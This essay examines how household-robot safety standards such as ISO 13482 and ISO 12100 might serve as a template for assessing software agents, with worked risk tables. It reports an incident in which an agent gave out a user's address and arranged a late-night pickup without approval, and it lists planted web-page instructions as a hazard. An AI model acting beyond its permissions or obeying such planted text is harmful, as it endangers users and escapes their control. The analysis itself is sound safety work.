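# Personal care robot safety standards as a template for general-purpose software agents

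## Household robots, safety standards and software agents: the basic terms

A personal care robot is a non-medical service robot that acts directly to improve people's quality of life. It might fetch a drink, help someone out of a bath or carry a passenger through a public building. Such a robot works among people and often touches them on purpose, so its makers cannot rely on the factory practice of keeping people and machines apart. Personal care robots have had their own international safety standard, ISO 13482, since 2014. It builds on more general standards for machinery.

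A software agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by using tools such as a browser, files, email or payments. By late 2026 companies were offering agents that shop, write emails and change software while their users do something else. People judging whether an agent is safe have little settled practice to draw on. Safety standards for household robots look like a promising source, because these robots also act on their own, in private settings, for people with no technical training. How much will transfer to agents depends on the assumptions behind the robot standards.

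### Which robots count

*Robotics* (ISO/TR 23482-2, 2019), ISO's technical report on applying ISO 13482, draws the clearest boundaries between types of robot, sorting them by purpose and by user.

| Category | Purpose | User | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care robot | Better quality of life, on a non-medical basis | Lay person who is not a patient | Mobile robot that fetches things on request; exoskeleton that adds to a healthy person's strength outside industry; self-balancing personal transporter |
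| Medical robot | Diagnosing, treating or monitoring patients, or making up for a disability | Patient or medical expert | Surgical robot; exoskeleton for an impaired limb |
| Household robot | Housework | Lay person who is not a patient | Robot vacuum cleaner; robot mower |
| Robot in industrial environments | Industrial automation | Worker | Welding robot; mobile robot in a warehouse |

ISO 13482 deals mainly with three types of personal care robot: mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots (such as exoskeletons) and person carriers. The 2019 drafters compare the mobile servant to a butler, a waiter, a secretary or a receptionist, because it may bring information as well as objects to its user.

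The same robot can fall into different categories depending on its use. A mobile robot is an industrial robot when it carries parts to an assembly line and a mobile servant when it fetches and carries things in a home. An exoskeleton is a medical device when a patient with a weak leg wears it and a physical assistant when a nurse wears it to lift that patient. A robot that serves meals and dispenses medication is both a personal care robot and a medical device, so its maker has to consider both sets of standards. The line between personal care and housework is less clear. ISO classifies the robot vacuum cleaner as a household robot, while *Robots at your service*, a consumer guide from the British standards body BSI, lists vacuuming among the things a personal care robot can do.

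A robot's classification depends heavily on what the manufacturer says it is for. When more than one category could fit, ISO lets the manufacturer choose the type, the intended use and the limits of use. Anyone who changes a robot's software beyond the manufacturer's specified limits, for example by giving a non-medical robot a medical task, must carry out a new risk assessment.

### Who writes the standards, and who has to follow them

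ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. Its technical committees draft standards, each of which needs the approval of at least 75% of the member bodies that vote. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) does the same work for electrical technology, and the two often develop standards together. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, works at the European level. A single standard can involve committees at the national, European and international levels. For the revision of ISO 13482, DIN lists responsible committees in Germany, at CEN and at ISO.

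None of these bodies can compel anyone to follow its standards. BSI tells consumers that a company breaks no law by ignoring the personal care standard. A company that falsely claims to follow it is misrepresenting its product, and after a serious incident a court could use the standard as a benchmark of good practice even against a company that never claimed compliance. A standard becomes more binding when a buyer writes it into a contract or a legislature refers to it. In the European Union, a product that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements.

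ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), usually known as ISO 12100, describes three tiers of machinery standards. It is the type A standard, which gives concepts and design principles for all machines. A type B standard covers one aspect of safety, or one kind of safeguard, across many machines. The American National Standards Institute's *ISO Type A-B-C Structure for Machinery Standards* lists examples such as ISO 13849-1, on the reliability of safety-related controls, and ISO 13850, on emergency stops. A type C standard gives detailed requirements for one machine or family of machines, as ISO 10218-1 does for industrial robots and ISO 13482 for personal care robots. Where a type C standard differs from a type A or B standard, the type C standard takes precedence.

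The arrangement saves labour because a committee writing about household robots does not have to define risk again or work out from scratch how an emergency stop should behave. It also lets people borrow from robot safety at different levels, from type A principles, which apply to machinery in general, to type C requirements, which apply to only one kind of machine.

### Hazard, risk and harm

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a moving arm, a battery or a cup of hot tea in a gripper. Under ISO 12100, designers assume that any hazard on a machine will eventually hurt someone unless there is a protective measure against it.

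Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually cited as Guide 51, is a guide for people who draft standards. It divides this probability into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Because of the last element, the same robot can pose different risks in two homes. Someone with a walking frame may not be able to step out of its way as an agile person would.

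A product's intended use covers how, by whom and where the manufacturer says it is designed to be used, normally in the instructions. If there are no instructions, intended use is determined under Guide 51 by "generally understood patterns of usage". Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can be predicted from ordinary human behaviour, such as a child climbing onto a serving robot's tray. The manufacturer cannot ignore this possibility, because predictable behaviour includes that of children, older people and people with disabilities.

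Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures are taken, and it is never zero. ISO and IEC point out that the public takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, when it can only mean protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm. They prefer drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

A designer may stop reducing risk once the remaining risk is acceptable. Guide 51 calls this level "tolerable risk" and defines it as what people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. In practice, the manufacturer decides where that level lies. The term is now disputed even in the type A standard, the most basic document in the field. CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage* reports that a draft revision of the standard failed a vote. It lists among the unresolved disputes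 that the EU's Machinery Regulation refers to residual risk and does not recognise tolerable risk. A further draft, DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), was open for public comment until 14 September 2026.

The definitions of harm differ too, and this difference matters more for software agents. ISO 12100 defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, leaving out pets, property and the environment. Guide 51 adds property and the environment. ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), falls between the two, mainly covering hazards to people but including domestic animals and property "where appropriate". None of the three mentions giving a private address to a stranger, though money spent by mistake might count as damage to property on a generous reading.

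### The three-step method

Designers must reduce risk in a fixed order. They first make the design itself safer, then add safeguards against the risks that the design could not remove, and then inform the user about any risks that remain.

ISO's 2019 guidance includes a worked example of a robot for older people living at home. The robot is 1.5 m tall and weighs 150 kg, with one arm on a wheeled base and a top speed of 1 m/s. It fetches objects, takes dirty cups back to the kitchen and pours drinks. The example specifies the limits of use before any protective measure: flat floors, no steps, slopes below 5°, and no knives or very hot objects.

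Suppose the hazard is that this robot runs into its user in the hallway. (The measures that follow are an illustration, simpler than a real assessment.)

- **Safe design.** The engineers change the machine. At full speed it carries ½ × 150 × 1² = 75 joules of kinetic energy. Halving its weight would halve that figure, and halving its speed would cut it to about 19 joules, so a lower top speed is the better bargain if users will put up with a slower robot. Rounded edges and padding help as well.
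- **Safeguards.** If a collision could still injure someone, the engineers add sensors and a control function that slows the robot as it approaches a person. A protective stop, meaning an orderly halt made to protect someone, is another option.
- **Information for the user.** The manual and the markings on the robot tell people about the remaining risk, for example that the robot may not detect someone lying on the floor.

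The engineers then reassess the residual risk and look for new hazards that their measures have created. For example, a robot that brakes hard may spill the drink it is carrying. The engineers repeat the process until they judge every remaining risk acceptable.

Guide 51 justifies this order on the grounds that protection built into the product will probably keep working, whereas experience shows that good guards can fail or that people defeat them, and users may not follow instructions. A manufacturer therefore cannot use a warning to make up for a design it could have improved. For example, writing "no sharp objects" in the manual does little if a user will predictably put a knife on the tray, so the manufacturer must first look for a design change that makes this less likely.

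### What software agents do unattended

An agent receives a goal and works out the steps, whereas an ordinary chatbot answers and then waits. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) describes an early agent, Cowork, which plans and carries out work on a folder of files without step-by-step prompts. An agent is "general-purpose" when nobody has fixed its tasks in advance.

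Anthropic opened a research preview of one such agent, Claude Duet, on 21 October 2026. Quasim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s new AI agent Claude Duet can work while users are away* that the agent monitors the user's connected apps through the day and keeps working in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer, while the user is away. Users can ask it to schedule meetings, prepare financial forecasts or build web applications, and it can use more than 6,000 connectors and plugins. It needs the user's approval before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes information. It is not allowed to trade securities or move money between accounts, even with approval.

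Meta's Muse, which appeared in September 2026, sends emails, books trips and makes purchases in the background, according to Lacsina (2026) in *Meta’s new AI can read your emails, spend your money and work*. Other agents work inside companies. On 23 November, Anthropic introduced Claude Ship, which reviews and fixes proposed changes to a team's software. It also approves them where the team's policy allows, so a change can go through without a person's approval.

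### No fixed use and no body

ISO 12100 defines a machine as an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, joined "for a specific application". A general-purpose software agent doesn't meet this definition, because it has no moving parts and its application depends on what the user asks it to do. Robot safety standards are written for products with a described use and physical hazards to people, and the question is how much of their method still applies to a product with neither.

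The lack of a defined intended use is probably the more serious of the two problems. An engineer can design to a limit such as "flat floors and slopes below 5°", and a laboratory can test it, but "meetings, forecasts and web applications" is a list of examples. ISO warns that even identical robots pose different risks in different surroundings or with different users, and an agent's surroundings are whichever accounts its owner has connected. The rule about altered software is no easier to apply. A robot owner has to act fairly deliberately to go beyond the manufacturer's limits, but an agent's user can give it an entirely new kind of task in one sentence, and it seems unrealistic to expect that user to do a risk assessment each time.

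Developers can still set some limits. Duet's ban on trading securities resembles the robot's ban on knives, and it might count as safe design, depending on how Anthropic enforces it. An agent without access to a brokerage account cannot trade, which is stronger protection than relying on an agent that has access but has learned to decline.

A software agent has no body, but it can still put people in physical danger through other people. Quasim mentions a reported incident in which Muse negotiated a sale on Facebook Marketplace, gave out the user's address and arranged a late-night pickup, all without the user's approval. A stranger at the door at night is a physical danger, but a designer working from a list of collisions, crushing points and battery fires would miss it.

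Household robots are also becoming more like software agents. In 2019 ISO described the autonomy of personal care robots as still low and often limited to simple decisions, and expected to expand the relevant clause as that changed. Robotics & Automation News' *LG to unveil bipedal humanoid robot CLOiD at CES 2027* (2026) reports that in December 2026 LG announced a two-legged humanoid for the home without disclosing what it is meant to do. If household humanoids are sold as general helpers, their makers too will have trouble describing an intended use.

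A manufacturer can support a claim that a household robot is safe with several kinds of evidence. Anyone can compare the design with the text of the standard, and engineers can provide a structured analysis of what could go wrong. Researchers have measured how much force and pressure people can tolerate from a robot. Failure rates show how reliable its speed limits and stop functions are, and behavioural tests show what the complete robot does in a staged situation. After the robot goes on sale, injuries and recalls form a field record. An outside body may also certify some of this. The developer of a software agent would have to find an equivalent for each kind of evidence, or explain why a user should accept the agent without it.

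## What ISO 13482 requires

ISO 13482, published in 2014, was the first safety standard for service robots, which do useful work for people outside industrial automation. According to ISO's 2019 guidance, the only international standard on robot safety before then was ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots. Much of ISO 13482 deals with physical contact between people and robots, which factories had mostly tried to prevent.

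To claim compliance, a manufacturer has to check the robot against ISO 13482, which is just under 80 pages long. The main clauses cover how to assess risks, how to address particular hazards, how well the safety-related controls must perform and what to tell the user. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a robot can comply without meeting many of the recommendations.

### Scope and exclusions

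The 2014 edition applies to any personal care robot, but the drafters singled out mobile servants, physical assistants and person carriers because these were the most commercialised types at the time. A robot can belong to more than one type. For example, an exoskeleton that carries its wearer is both a physical assistant and a person carrier, so its maker has to find the requirements for both.

ISO excludes several kinds of robot from the standard:

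- robots that travel faster than 20 km/h
- toys
- robots that fly or travel on water
- industrial robots
- medical devices
- robots for military use or for use by public forces such as the police

ISO adds in a note that the same safety principles can still be useful for these machines. It therefore had no objection to people applying the method outside the standard's scope, though it had only robots in mind.

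The standard's scope depends partly on where the robot is used. Under the 2019 guidance, a driverless vehicle with a top speed of 20 km/h counts as a person carrier, but once it is used on public roads it counts as a road vehicle and falls under different rules. The standard also assumes that the owner has installed and maintained the robot properly and uses it for its intended purpose or in ways the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen.

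### Eight matters to consider for every design

The manufacturer must carry out a risk assessment under ISO 12100, the general machinery standard. An annex to ISO 13482 lists typical hazards of personal care robots, but ISO warns that a particular robot may present others. The manufacturer must therefore look for hazards in every design, and must pay particular attention to eight matters. The examples in the table do not come from the standard.

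| Matter to consider | Example |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty in the robot's own decisions, and hazards from wrong ones | The robot takes a bottle of cleaning fluid for a bottle of water |
| Differences in knowledge, experience and physical condition among users and other exposed people | A visitor with poor eyesight has never seen the robot before |
| Normal but unexpected movement of the robot | The robot backs out of a corner, as programmed, into someone behind it |
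| Unexpected movement of people, animals or other things to be protected | A cat jumps off a shelf in front of the robot |
| Unintended movement of the robot | The arm drifts after a fault |
| Unexpected floors and surroundings (mobile robots) | Someone has just mopped the kitchen |
| Uncertainty about the objects that the robot handles (mobile servants) | A vase is more fragile than it looks |
| Fit to the human body and its variations (physical assistants and person carriers) | The joint of an exoskeleton does not line up with a short person's knee |

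The list usefully separates normal but unexpected movement from unintended movement. A robot with no fault can still hurt someone who did not expect it to move, and an engineer who looked only for malfunctions would miss that hazard. The first two items on the list would need little rewording for a software agent, but the last has no counterpart.

After applying protective measures, the manufacturer has to prove that the remaining risk is acceptable for the robot's application and intended use. If the manufacturer relies on outside data, such as a study of how much pressure people can bear, it must show that the data are appropriate for its robot.

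### From batteries to navigation errors

Clause 5 sorts the hazards into fifteen groups. Many are common in electrical appliances, such as battery charging, stored energy, static electricity, noise and heat, electromagnetic interference, and parts that wear out. Others concern the robot's shape, its moving parts, the user's posture and stress, and starting up or restarting the robot. Hazards from the robot's motion, including falling over or running into someone, take up by far the most space, at about eight pages. The last few groups are more specific to robots that act on their own and cover wrong decisions, people who have not noticed the robot, difficult surroundings, and errors in working out where the robot is and where it should go.

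For each group, the standard sets out measures in the order of the three-step method. Take people who have not noticed the robot. A designer could first make the robot tall and brightly coloured enough to see from across a room. If someone might still step backwards into it, the designer could add a warning sound, or a sensor that makes the robot wait. The manual could then tell the owner to introduce visitors to the robot. (Again, this is an illustration of the pattern and not the text of the clause.)

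ISO 13482 lets manufacturers use measures other than those it lists where appropriate. This flexibility seems necessary because these products were barely on the market when the drafters wrote the standard. However, two robots can both comply while relying on quite different protections. A buyer would therefore learn more from a robot's risk assessment than from a claim of compliance, but will probably never see the assessment.

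The biggest difference from factory practice is the absence of fences. An industrial robot's guards are installed in the building, but a personal care robot usually carries its protective devices, so its protected zones move with it. The 2014 edition defines several of these zones. Suppose, with invented distances, that a servant robot is coming down a hallway towards its owner. Its sensors reach four metres ahead, and the area they cover is the *monitored space*. At two metres, the owner enters the *safeguarded space*, where the robot has to start a safety-related function such as slowing down or changing course. At half a metre, the owner enters the *protective stop space*, where the robot must stop. The standard allows the zones to change shape with the robot and its application.

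A robot can stop when a person comes near, but it needs other options too, because tasks such as handing over a cup of tea require it to get close to people. The 2019 guidance therefore suggests matching the robot's speed to the distance and relative speed of whatever is in its way. For contact that is part of the task, the manufacturer should keep forces low enough to avoid pain or discomfort and plan how the robot makes and breaks contact. The manufacturer should also aim to prevent accidental contact, above all hard collisions and clamping. The manufacturer decides which kinds of contact to permit, which ISO calls "allowed contact".

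### Clause 5.12: when the robot decides wrongly

Clause 5.12 covers "hazards due to incorrect autonomous decisions and actions". The harm comes from the robot's choice of what to do, and can occur even when every motor and sensor is working as designed. This is the part of the standard closest to the problem with software agents.

The manufacturer must make sure that wrong decisions do not create an unacceptable risk. It can do this by making the decisions more reliable or by limiting the effect of a wrong one.

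A hypothetical robot that fetches ten drinks a day and picks up the wrong container once in every thousand attempts will make a mistake about every 100 days. If engineers make its recognition ten times better, it will make one about every 1,000 days. That is an excellent record if the robot brings orange juice instead of water, but a terrible one if it brings drain cleaner. Once the company has sold ten thousand of these improved robots, it can expect about ten such mistakes a day.

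If the household instead keeps the drain cleaner in a cupboard the robot cannot open, the robot still makes mistakes, but the worst outcome is the wrong drink, so the error rate affects only convenience.

The two approaches also require different evidence. To show that decisions are reliable, the manufacturer needs an error rate, which is reliable only to the extent that the test kitchen resembles the customer's. Rare errors also take many trials to measure. A limit on the effect is usually easier to check, because an inspector can see whether the arm reaches the cupboard or the gripper can turn the handle. Where both approaches would work, limiting the effect seems better.

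Unfortunately, restricting what a robot can do also makes it less useful. A robot that cannot touch anything dangerous cannot cook dinner, and many of the tasks people most want help with involve something that could hurt them. Developers of software agents face the same trade-off. A spending cap limits the damage from a foolish purchase however poor the agent's judgement, but it also prevents the agent from booking an expensive trip that the user wants. Asking the user to confirm is a compromise that works only as long as the user reads the question.

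The clause is only about a page long, despite its importance to autonomous machines, and few tests support it. In its 2020 technical report on test methods, ISO describes fifteen tests of whether a mobile robot stays upright while travelling, including braking on a surface with uneven grip, turning on a slope and crossing a gap. It describes only one test, for object identification, under "reliability of autonomous decisions and actions".

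A robot can identify an object correctly and still make a bad choice about what to do with it. For example, it might recognise a kettle of boiling water and then carry it to a toddler who has pointed at it. A general-purpose agent makes such choices constantly, and a recognition test would be a poor measure of how well it makes them.

### Who is responsible for the robot's decisions

ISO's 2019 guidance makes the manufacturer fully responsible for a robot's autonomous actions. The robot cannot be responsible for them, and a user who was using the robot as intended is not responsible for harm that comes from its decisions. The manufacturer therefore has to judge carefully which decisions the robot can make alone without an unacceptable risk.

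This guidance has no legal force of its own, and courts will apply their own law on liability. Its practical effect is on design, because an engineer who accepts this allocation cannot treat a hazard as resolved by writing in the risk assessment that the owner should have been watching the robot.

ISO explains that the manufacturer "still" carries full responsibility because these robots have so little autonomy. Read literally, this leaves room for responsibility to shift to someone else as robots become more capable, though it is hard to see who that would be. A more autonomous robot leaves its user with less control and less chance to notice a mistake in time, which seems to strengthen the case for holding the manufacturer responsible. The best argument for holding the owner responsible is that a capable robot takes on whatever its owner asks for, including tasks the manufacturer never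 considered, and the owner at least chooses the request.

That argument is stronger for software agents. The guidance protects users only when they use the product as intended, and nobody has written down the intended use of an agent with open-ended tasks. A developer could describe that use so broadly that it accepts responsibility for almost everything, or so narrowly that most ordinary customers fall outside the description. I expect its lawyers would prefer the narrow version. Borrowing the rule on responsibility would therefore achieve little without some control over how developers describe intended use.

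### The draft second edition

ISO put a substantially revised draft of the second edition of ISO 13482 to a vote between August and November 2024, under the new title *Safety requirements for service robots*.

| | 2014 edition | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Robots covered | Personal care robots | Service robots in personal and professional use |
| Main division | Mobile servants, physical assistants, person carriers | Stationary, mobile and wearable robots |
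| Carrying people | Covered | No requirements |
| Cleaning robots and lawn mowers | Not named among the exclusions | Excluded where IEC standards cover them |
| What it protects | Mainly people; animals and property where appropriate | Primarily human safety |
| Cybersecurity and data privacy | No separate clause | Separate clause |
| Robots that use lifts | No separate clause | Separate clause |

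The wider scope includes robots that work for businesses, such as a delivery robot in a hotel, and the clause on lifts is presumably meant for such buildings. The draft excludes robot vacuum cleaners, whose status was previously uncertain and which other standards now cover. It also excludes driverless industrial trucks and certain self-driving cargo carriers. If a robot has several intended uses and only one of them is within the scope, the standard still applies to it.

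The revision has mixed effects on the standard's usefulness as a template for software agents. It removes the phrase about domestic animals and property from the scope, which moves the standard further from the financial losses that an agent is likely to cause. But the new clause has headings for data privacy, data security and control over who has access to the robot, all of which matter a great deal for an agent. The clause may exist mainly because a hacked robot is physically dangerous, but a robot with a camera in the bedroom can also harm its owner without moving, and it makes sense for the committee to address that somewhere.

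The clause on autonomous decisions, clause 4.12 in the 2024 draft, still takes up about a page, although ISO expected in 2019 that it would grow. Length is a crude measure, since a committee can rewrite a page completely without making it longer, and the final text may differ from the draft. But a page is less than one might have hoped for, given that language models went from a research topic to a common way of instructing robots between 2019 and 2024.

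ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025 and still listed it as under development in June 2026. There was no sign of a published edition by early December 2026, so the 2014 text remains in force almost thirteen years after it came out.

### Criticisms of the standard

Pericle Salvini and colleagues have criticised how the standard handles bystanders in public spaces. The text gives some grounds for this, since ISO defines a user as either the person who operates the robot or the person who benefits from its service, and a passer-by in a shopping centre is neither. However, hazard identification must also consider "other exposed persons", and the standard's protected objects include any human. The weak point is the last step of the three-step method, because a manual can warn the owner that the robot may not detect someone lying on the floor, but a bystander will not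 have read it. Manufacturers therefore have to protect bystanders through design, safeguards and whatever the robot's markings and signals can convey in a second or two.

Software agents also have bystanders, such as people who receive an agent's email or sell something to it without ever having agreed to its terms of use.

The legal scholar Eduard Fosch-Villaronga has criticised the standard for its confusing categories and its treatment of differences between human bodies. The committee seems to have partly addressed the first objection by sorting robots into stationary, mobile and wearable. This is simpler than asking whether a machine resembles a servant or an assistant, because anyone can see whether a person is wearing it. The line between wearable robots and medical devices is no clearer than before, since it still depends on the robot's purpose.

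ISO 13482 covers users of any age or capability, but its drafters acknowledged that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data existed on injury from impacts. They suggested that future editions might include fuller figures for children, older people and pregnant women. In a footnote, they also warned manufacturers to consider whether the figures in two supporting standards suit the robot's intended users, especially elderly people and children. One of those standards concerns how far away a safeguard must be, given how fast people approach a machine. The 2024 draft has the same footnote, so a company making robots for frail people still has to work out for itself whether some of the basic numbers apply to those users.

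Another complaint is that the standard leaves out ethics. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes its hazards as safety hazards "but not ethical" ones, and BSI told consumers the same thing, adding that further standards would follow. One that did was BS 8611, a British guide to ethical risk assessment. It defines an ethical risk as a possible ethical harm arising from exposure to a hazard, and gives advice on reducing the impact of each risk and checking whether the measures have worked. BS 8611 applies the familiar hazard-and-risk method to a wider idea of harm, which is an encouraging precedent for software agents because it suggests that the method doesn't depend on the harm being physical. The drawback of a separate document is that a manufacturer can comply fully with ISO 13482 without reading it.

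The last criticism concerns use after the sale. Nakabo (2019), in *A Standard for Safety Management of Personal Care Robots*, argues that a robot's safety depends on how people operate and manage it as well as on the machine itself. A care home might buy a compliant robot and run it at full speed along a corridor where residents use walking frames. Nakabo's paper presents JIS Y 1001, a Japanese standard for organisations that provide services with such robots. ISO 13482, by contrast, places its requirements on the manufacturer and supplier, and influences how the care home uses the robot mainly through the manual. This gap would probably be wider for software agents, because an employer who deploys one also decides which accounts it can use and whether anyone reviews its work.

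### A consensus document

Compliance with ISO 13482 is evidence that a manufacturer has addressed the hazards that a group of specialists thought important, using measures they considered reasonable. National standards bodies voted to approve the specialists' standard. Compliance is useful because a committee with decades of machinery experience will think of things that a robotics start-up would miss, such as what a robot's arm does when power returns after a failure.

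Showing that the standard reduces injuries would require comparing robots that follow it with similar robots that do not, or comparing injury rates before and after its adoption. The drafters could not have done this in 2014 because very few personal care robots were in use. They also had no agreed data on what injures people when they wrote the limits on contact. The test methods came later, in a technical report. In 2020 ISO advised readers to apply them "with care" and reported that nobody had broadly implemented or evaluated them. Too few facilities in the world could carry out the tests for laboratories to run formal round-robin trials, in which several laboratories test the same thing and compare results.

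A standard for software agents would also start from experts' best judgement, written down before there were injury figures. I think this would still be better than waiting for the figures. But complying with such a standard would show only that a developer had followed expert advice, and users would be wrong to take it as a measured level of safety.

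## A risk assessment step by step, for a household robot and for a software agent

ISO 13482 requires a risk assessment that follows ISO 12100, the same procedure that makers of industrial robots use. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218-1 and finds that the drafters reduced a chapter on hazards and risk to the single requirement to assess the robot under ISO 12100.

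Engineers first define the limits of the machine. They then list its hazards, estimate the risk from each one and decide whether that risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they try to reduce it and estimate again. None of these steps requires a physical product, so a developer can at least attempt them for a software agent.

### The robot's limits

According to ISO's 2012 technical report on machinery risk assessment, the first step aims to describe clearly the machine's properties and capabilities, its intended use and foreseeable misuse, and its surroundings. ISO's 2019 guidance does this for the 150 kg robot that fetches and carries objects for older people. Its four-wheeled base can travel in any direction at up to 1 m/s. Its arm ends in a three-fingered gripper that lifts up to 2 kg. The robot also has a folding tray and a 48-volt lithium-ion battery. The user starts a task by speaking, by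 pressing a button on a phone or remote control, or by putting something on the tray or taking it off. The robot then finds, grasps and delivers the object without help. ISO classes it as a high-risk mobile servant because it has an arm and is neither small nor light.

The drafters added some of the limits, such as the ban on knives and very hot objects, partway through the assessment to rule out certain hazards and simplify the rest of the work. If they couldn't do this, the list of hazards might never end. But a manufacturer could also use limits to exclude hazards it has failed to solve. ISO advises reserving them for foreseeable misuse that design cannot eliminate. An older person who sends a robot to fetch tea probably wants it hot, so the engineers still have to consider scalds.

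### From a hazard to an index

ISO calls hazard identification the most important step, because a team can't reduce a risk it hasn't noticed. ISO warns that inexperienced teams may rely too much on the standards' lists of typical hazards. Each entry in a team's own list should describe an accident involving the particular machine being assessed. "Crushing" is too vague, and ISO prefers something like fingers crushed by the down-stroke of a press while someone adjusts the workpiece. An entry for the household robot might be that it drives into the user in the hallway, and she falls and breaks her hip.

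The engineers then grade each hazard on four elements. ISO's 2019 guidance uses a risk graph, a decision tree that converts the four grades into an index from 1 to 6.

| Element | Grades |
|---|---|
| Severity (S) | S1: slight injury, usually reversible. S2: serious injury, usually irreversible |
| Exposure (F) | F1: seldom or brief. F2: frequent or long |
| Occurrence (O) | O1: very unlikely. O2: likely to happen sometime. O3: likely to happen frequently |
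| Avoidance (A) | A1: the person can notice and has time to get away. A2: the person cannot avoid the harm |

Engineers consider similar elements when they decide how reliable a robot's safety-related controls must be. According to *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026), the ratings for those controls account for at least severity, exposure and the chance of avoiding harm.

Assigning the grades takes a lot of judgement. The graph comes from ISO's machinery report, whose 2006 committee draft defines them more precisely for a factory example. In that example, exposure is frequent if it happens more than twice a shift or for more than 15 minutes in total. Harm counts as avoidable if, for instance, the parts move slower than 0.25 m/s and the worker knows the risks and the warning signs.

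The full set of results fits in a small table.

| | O1, A1 | O1, A2 | O2, A1 | O2, A2 | O3, A1 | O3, A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, any exposure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| S2, F1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| S2, F2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

An index of 1 or 2 is a low risk, 3 or 4 a medium risk, and 5 or 6 a high risk. The manufacturer chooses the highest index it will accept and normally justifies the choice. In the factory example this threshold is 2, and the examples below use the same one.

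In this table, a serious injury with frequent exposure scores at least 3, even if the accident is unlikely and easy to avoid. To bring the score down to 2, engineers have to make the injury less severe or expose people to the hazard less often. Slight injuries never score above 2, however often they happen.

In the factory example, a paper trimmer's press comes down on the stack with a force of 1,000 newtons and could crush a worker's hand. Training alone lowered the index from 4 to 3, and ISO advised against relying on it. A control that needs both hands, and so keeps them away from the press, lowered the index to 2. The lowest index, 1, came from combining a more reliable pedal control with lower pressure until the press reached the stack, so that a hand caught underneath would suffer only a slight injury.

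The risk of electrocution was harder to reduce. Its risk index started at 5, and either regular insulation checks or a device that detects leaking current lowered it only to 4. ISO recommended assessing the measures in combination, but even together they could not have lowered the index below 3 unless the severity or exposure also changed.

### The robot, before and after

ISO's robot is meant for older people in general. In this example, the user is 80, lives alone and walks with a frame. The scores in the table are illustrative and do not come from ISO.

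| Hazard | Before | Index | Measure | After | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot knocks her over in the hallway | S2 F2 O2 A2 | 5 | Slows to 0.25 m/s near people and stops before contact | S2 F2 O1 A2 | 4 |
| Hot tea spills on her | S2 F1 O2 A2 | 3 | Cup holder with a lid | S2 F1 O1 A2 | 2 |
| The gripper pinches her fingers | S1 F2 O3 A1 | 2 | Softer fingers and a weaker grip | S1 F2 O2 A1 | 1 |
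| The battery catches fire | S2 F2 O2 A2 | 5 | Battery monitoring and automatic cut-off | S2 F2 O1 A2 | 4 |

Slowing the robot to 0.25 m/s cuts its kinetic energy from 75 joules to about 5 and gives a person two metres away eight seconds to react instead of two. For an agile adult, that would lower the rating to A1 and the index to 3. But this user might not get out of the way in time, so the rating stays at A2 and the index at 4.

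The engineers could reach 2 by reducing her exposure, for example by having the robot move mostly while she is sitting down. They could also try to show that a collision at this speed would only bruise her. They would need data on falls among frail people to support that claim, because a fall is more dangerous than the collision itself.

A robot's shape can also keep people away from a hazard. Fraunhofer IPA's *Safe Human-Robot Interaction* gives the example of Care-O-bot 3, a service robot whose designers made the operator safer by giving the arm a separate working side. Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute, helped draft ISO 13482.

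A slower robot, however, blocks the hallway for longer, and the user may trip while trying to squeeze past. Belzile, Wanang-Siyapdjie and colleagues (2025), in *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment*, use the same four elements for a wheeled robot on a building site, and likewise rescore the risks after choosing their measures.

Other engineers would fill in this table differently. Many would give the battery O1 from the start, because lithium-ion batteries are a mature technology. ISO doesn't expect different teams to produce identical scores, and it says the benefit of a risk assessment comes more from the discipline of the process than from the precision of the results. An index of 4 doesn't mean that a hazard is twice as dangerous as one with an index of 2. The numbers are useful for deciding what to work on first and for checking whether a measure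 has changed anything.

### An invented software agent

The author invented the agent in this example and its scores. The agent runs on the same woman's computer and has access to her email, a browser, her files and a payment card linked to her savings. She uses it to pay bills, order groceries, answer routine messages and keep her documents in order.

It is fairly easy to describe what the agent can do, because its permissions are a list. Its intended use might be "household paperwork and shopping", which is already vague. Its user will probably also ask it to deal with a letter from the hospital, or with a man who rang about her pension, and these are foreseeable misuses. Its surroundings include the whole web and an inbox that anyone with her email address can write to.

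The grades also need new definitions:

- **Severity.** S1 is a loss that she can reverse within a few days at little cost. S2 is a loss that is permanent, or that leads to hardship or physical danger.
- **Exposure.** F2 means that the agent does the relevant kind of thing more than twice a day.
- **Occurrence.** The grades keep ISO's wording.
- **Avoidance.** A1 means that someone can notice the mistake in time to stop or undo it.

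The new severity scale keeps ISO's distinction between reversible and irreversible harm, which suits software rather well.

| Hazard | Before | Index | Measure | After | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying the wrong party | S2 F1 O2 A2 | 3 | Prepaid card holding £100 | S1 F1 O2 A2 | 1 |
| Deleting her files | S2 F2 O2 A2 | 5 | No permission to delete, and storage that keeps old versions | S1 F2 O2 A1 | 1 |
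| Disclosing private data | S2 F2 O2 A2 | 5 | Confirmation before each message to a new recipient | S2 F2 O2 A1 | 4 |
| Obeying instructions planted in a web page | S2 F2 A2, O unknown | 4 to 6 | Web browsing kept apart from email, files and the card | S1 F2 O3 A2 | 2 |

With the prepaid card, she can lose only £100 to a fake invoice. A card that refilled automatically from her savings would give no protection.

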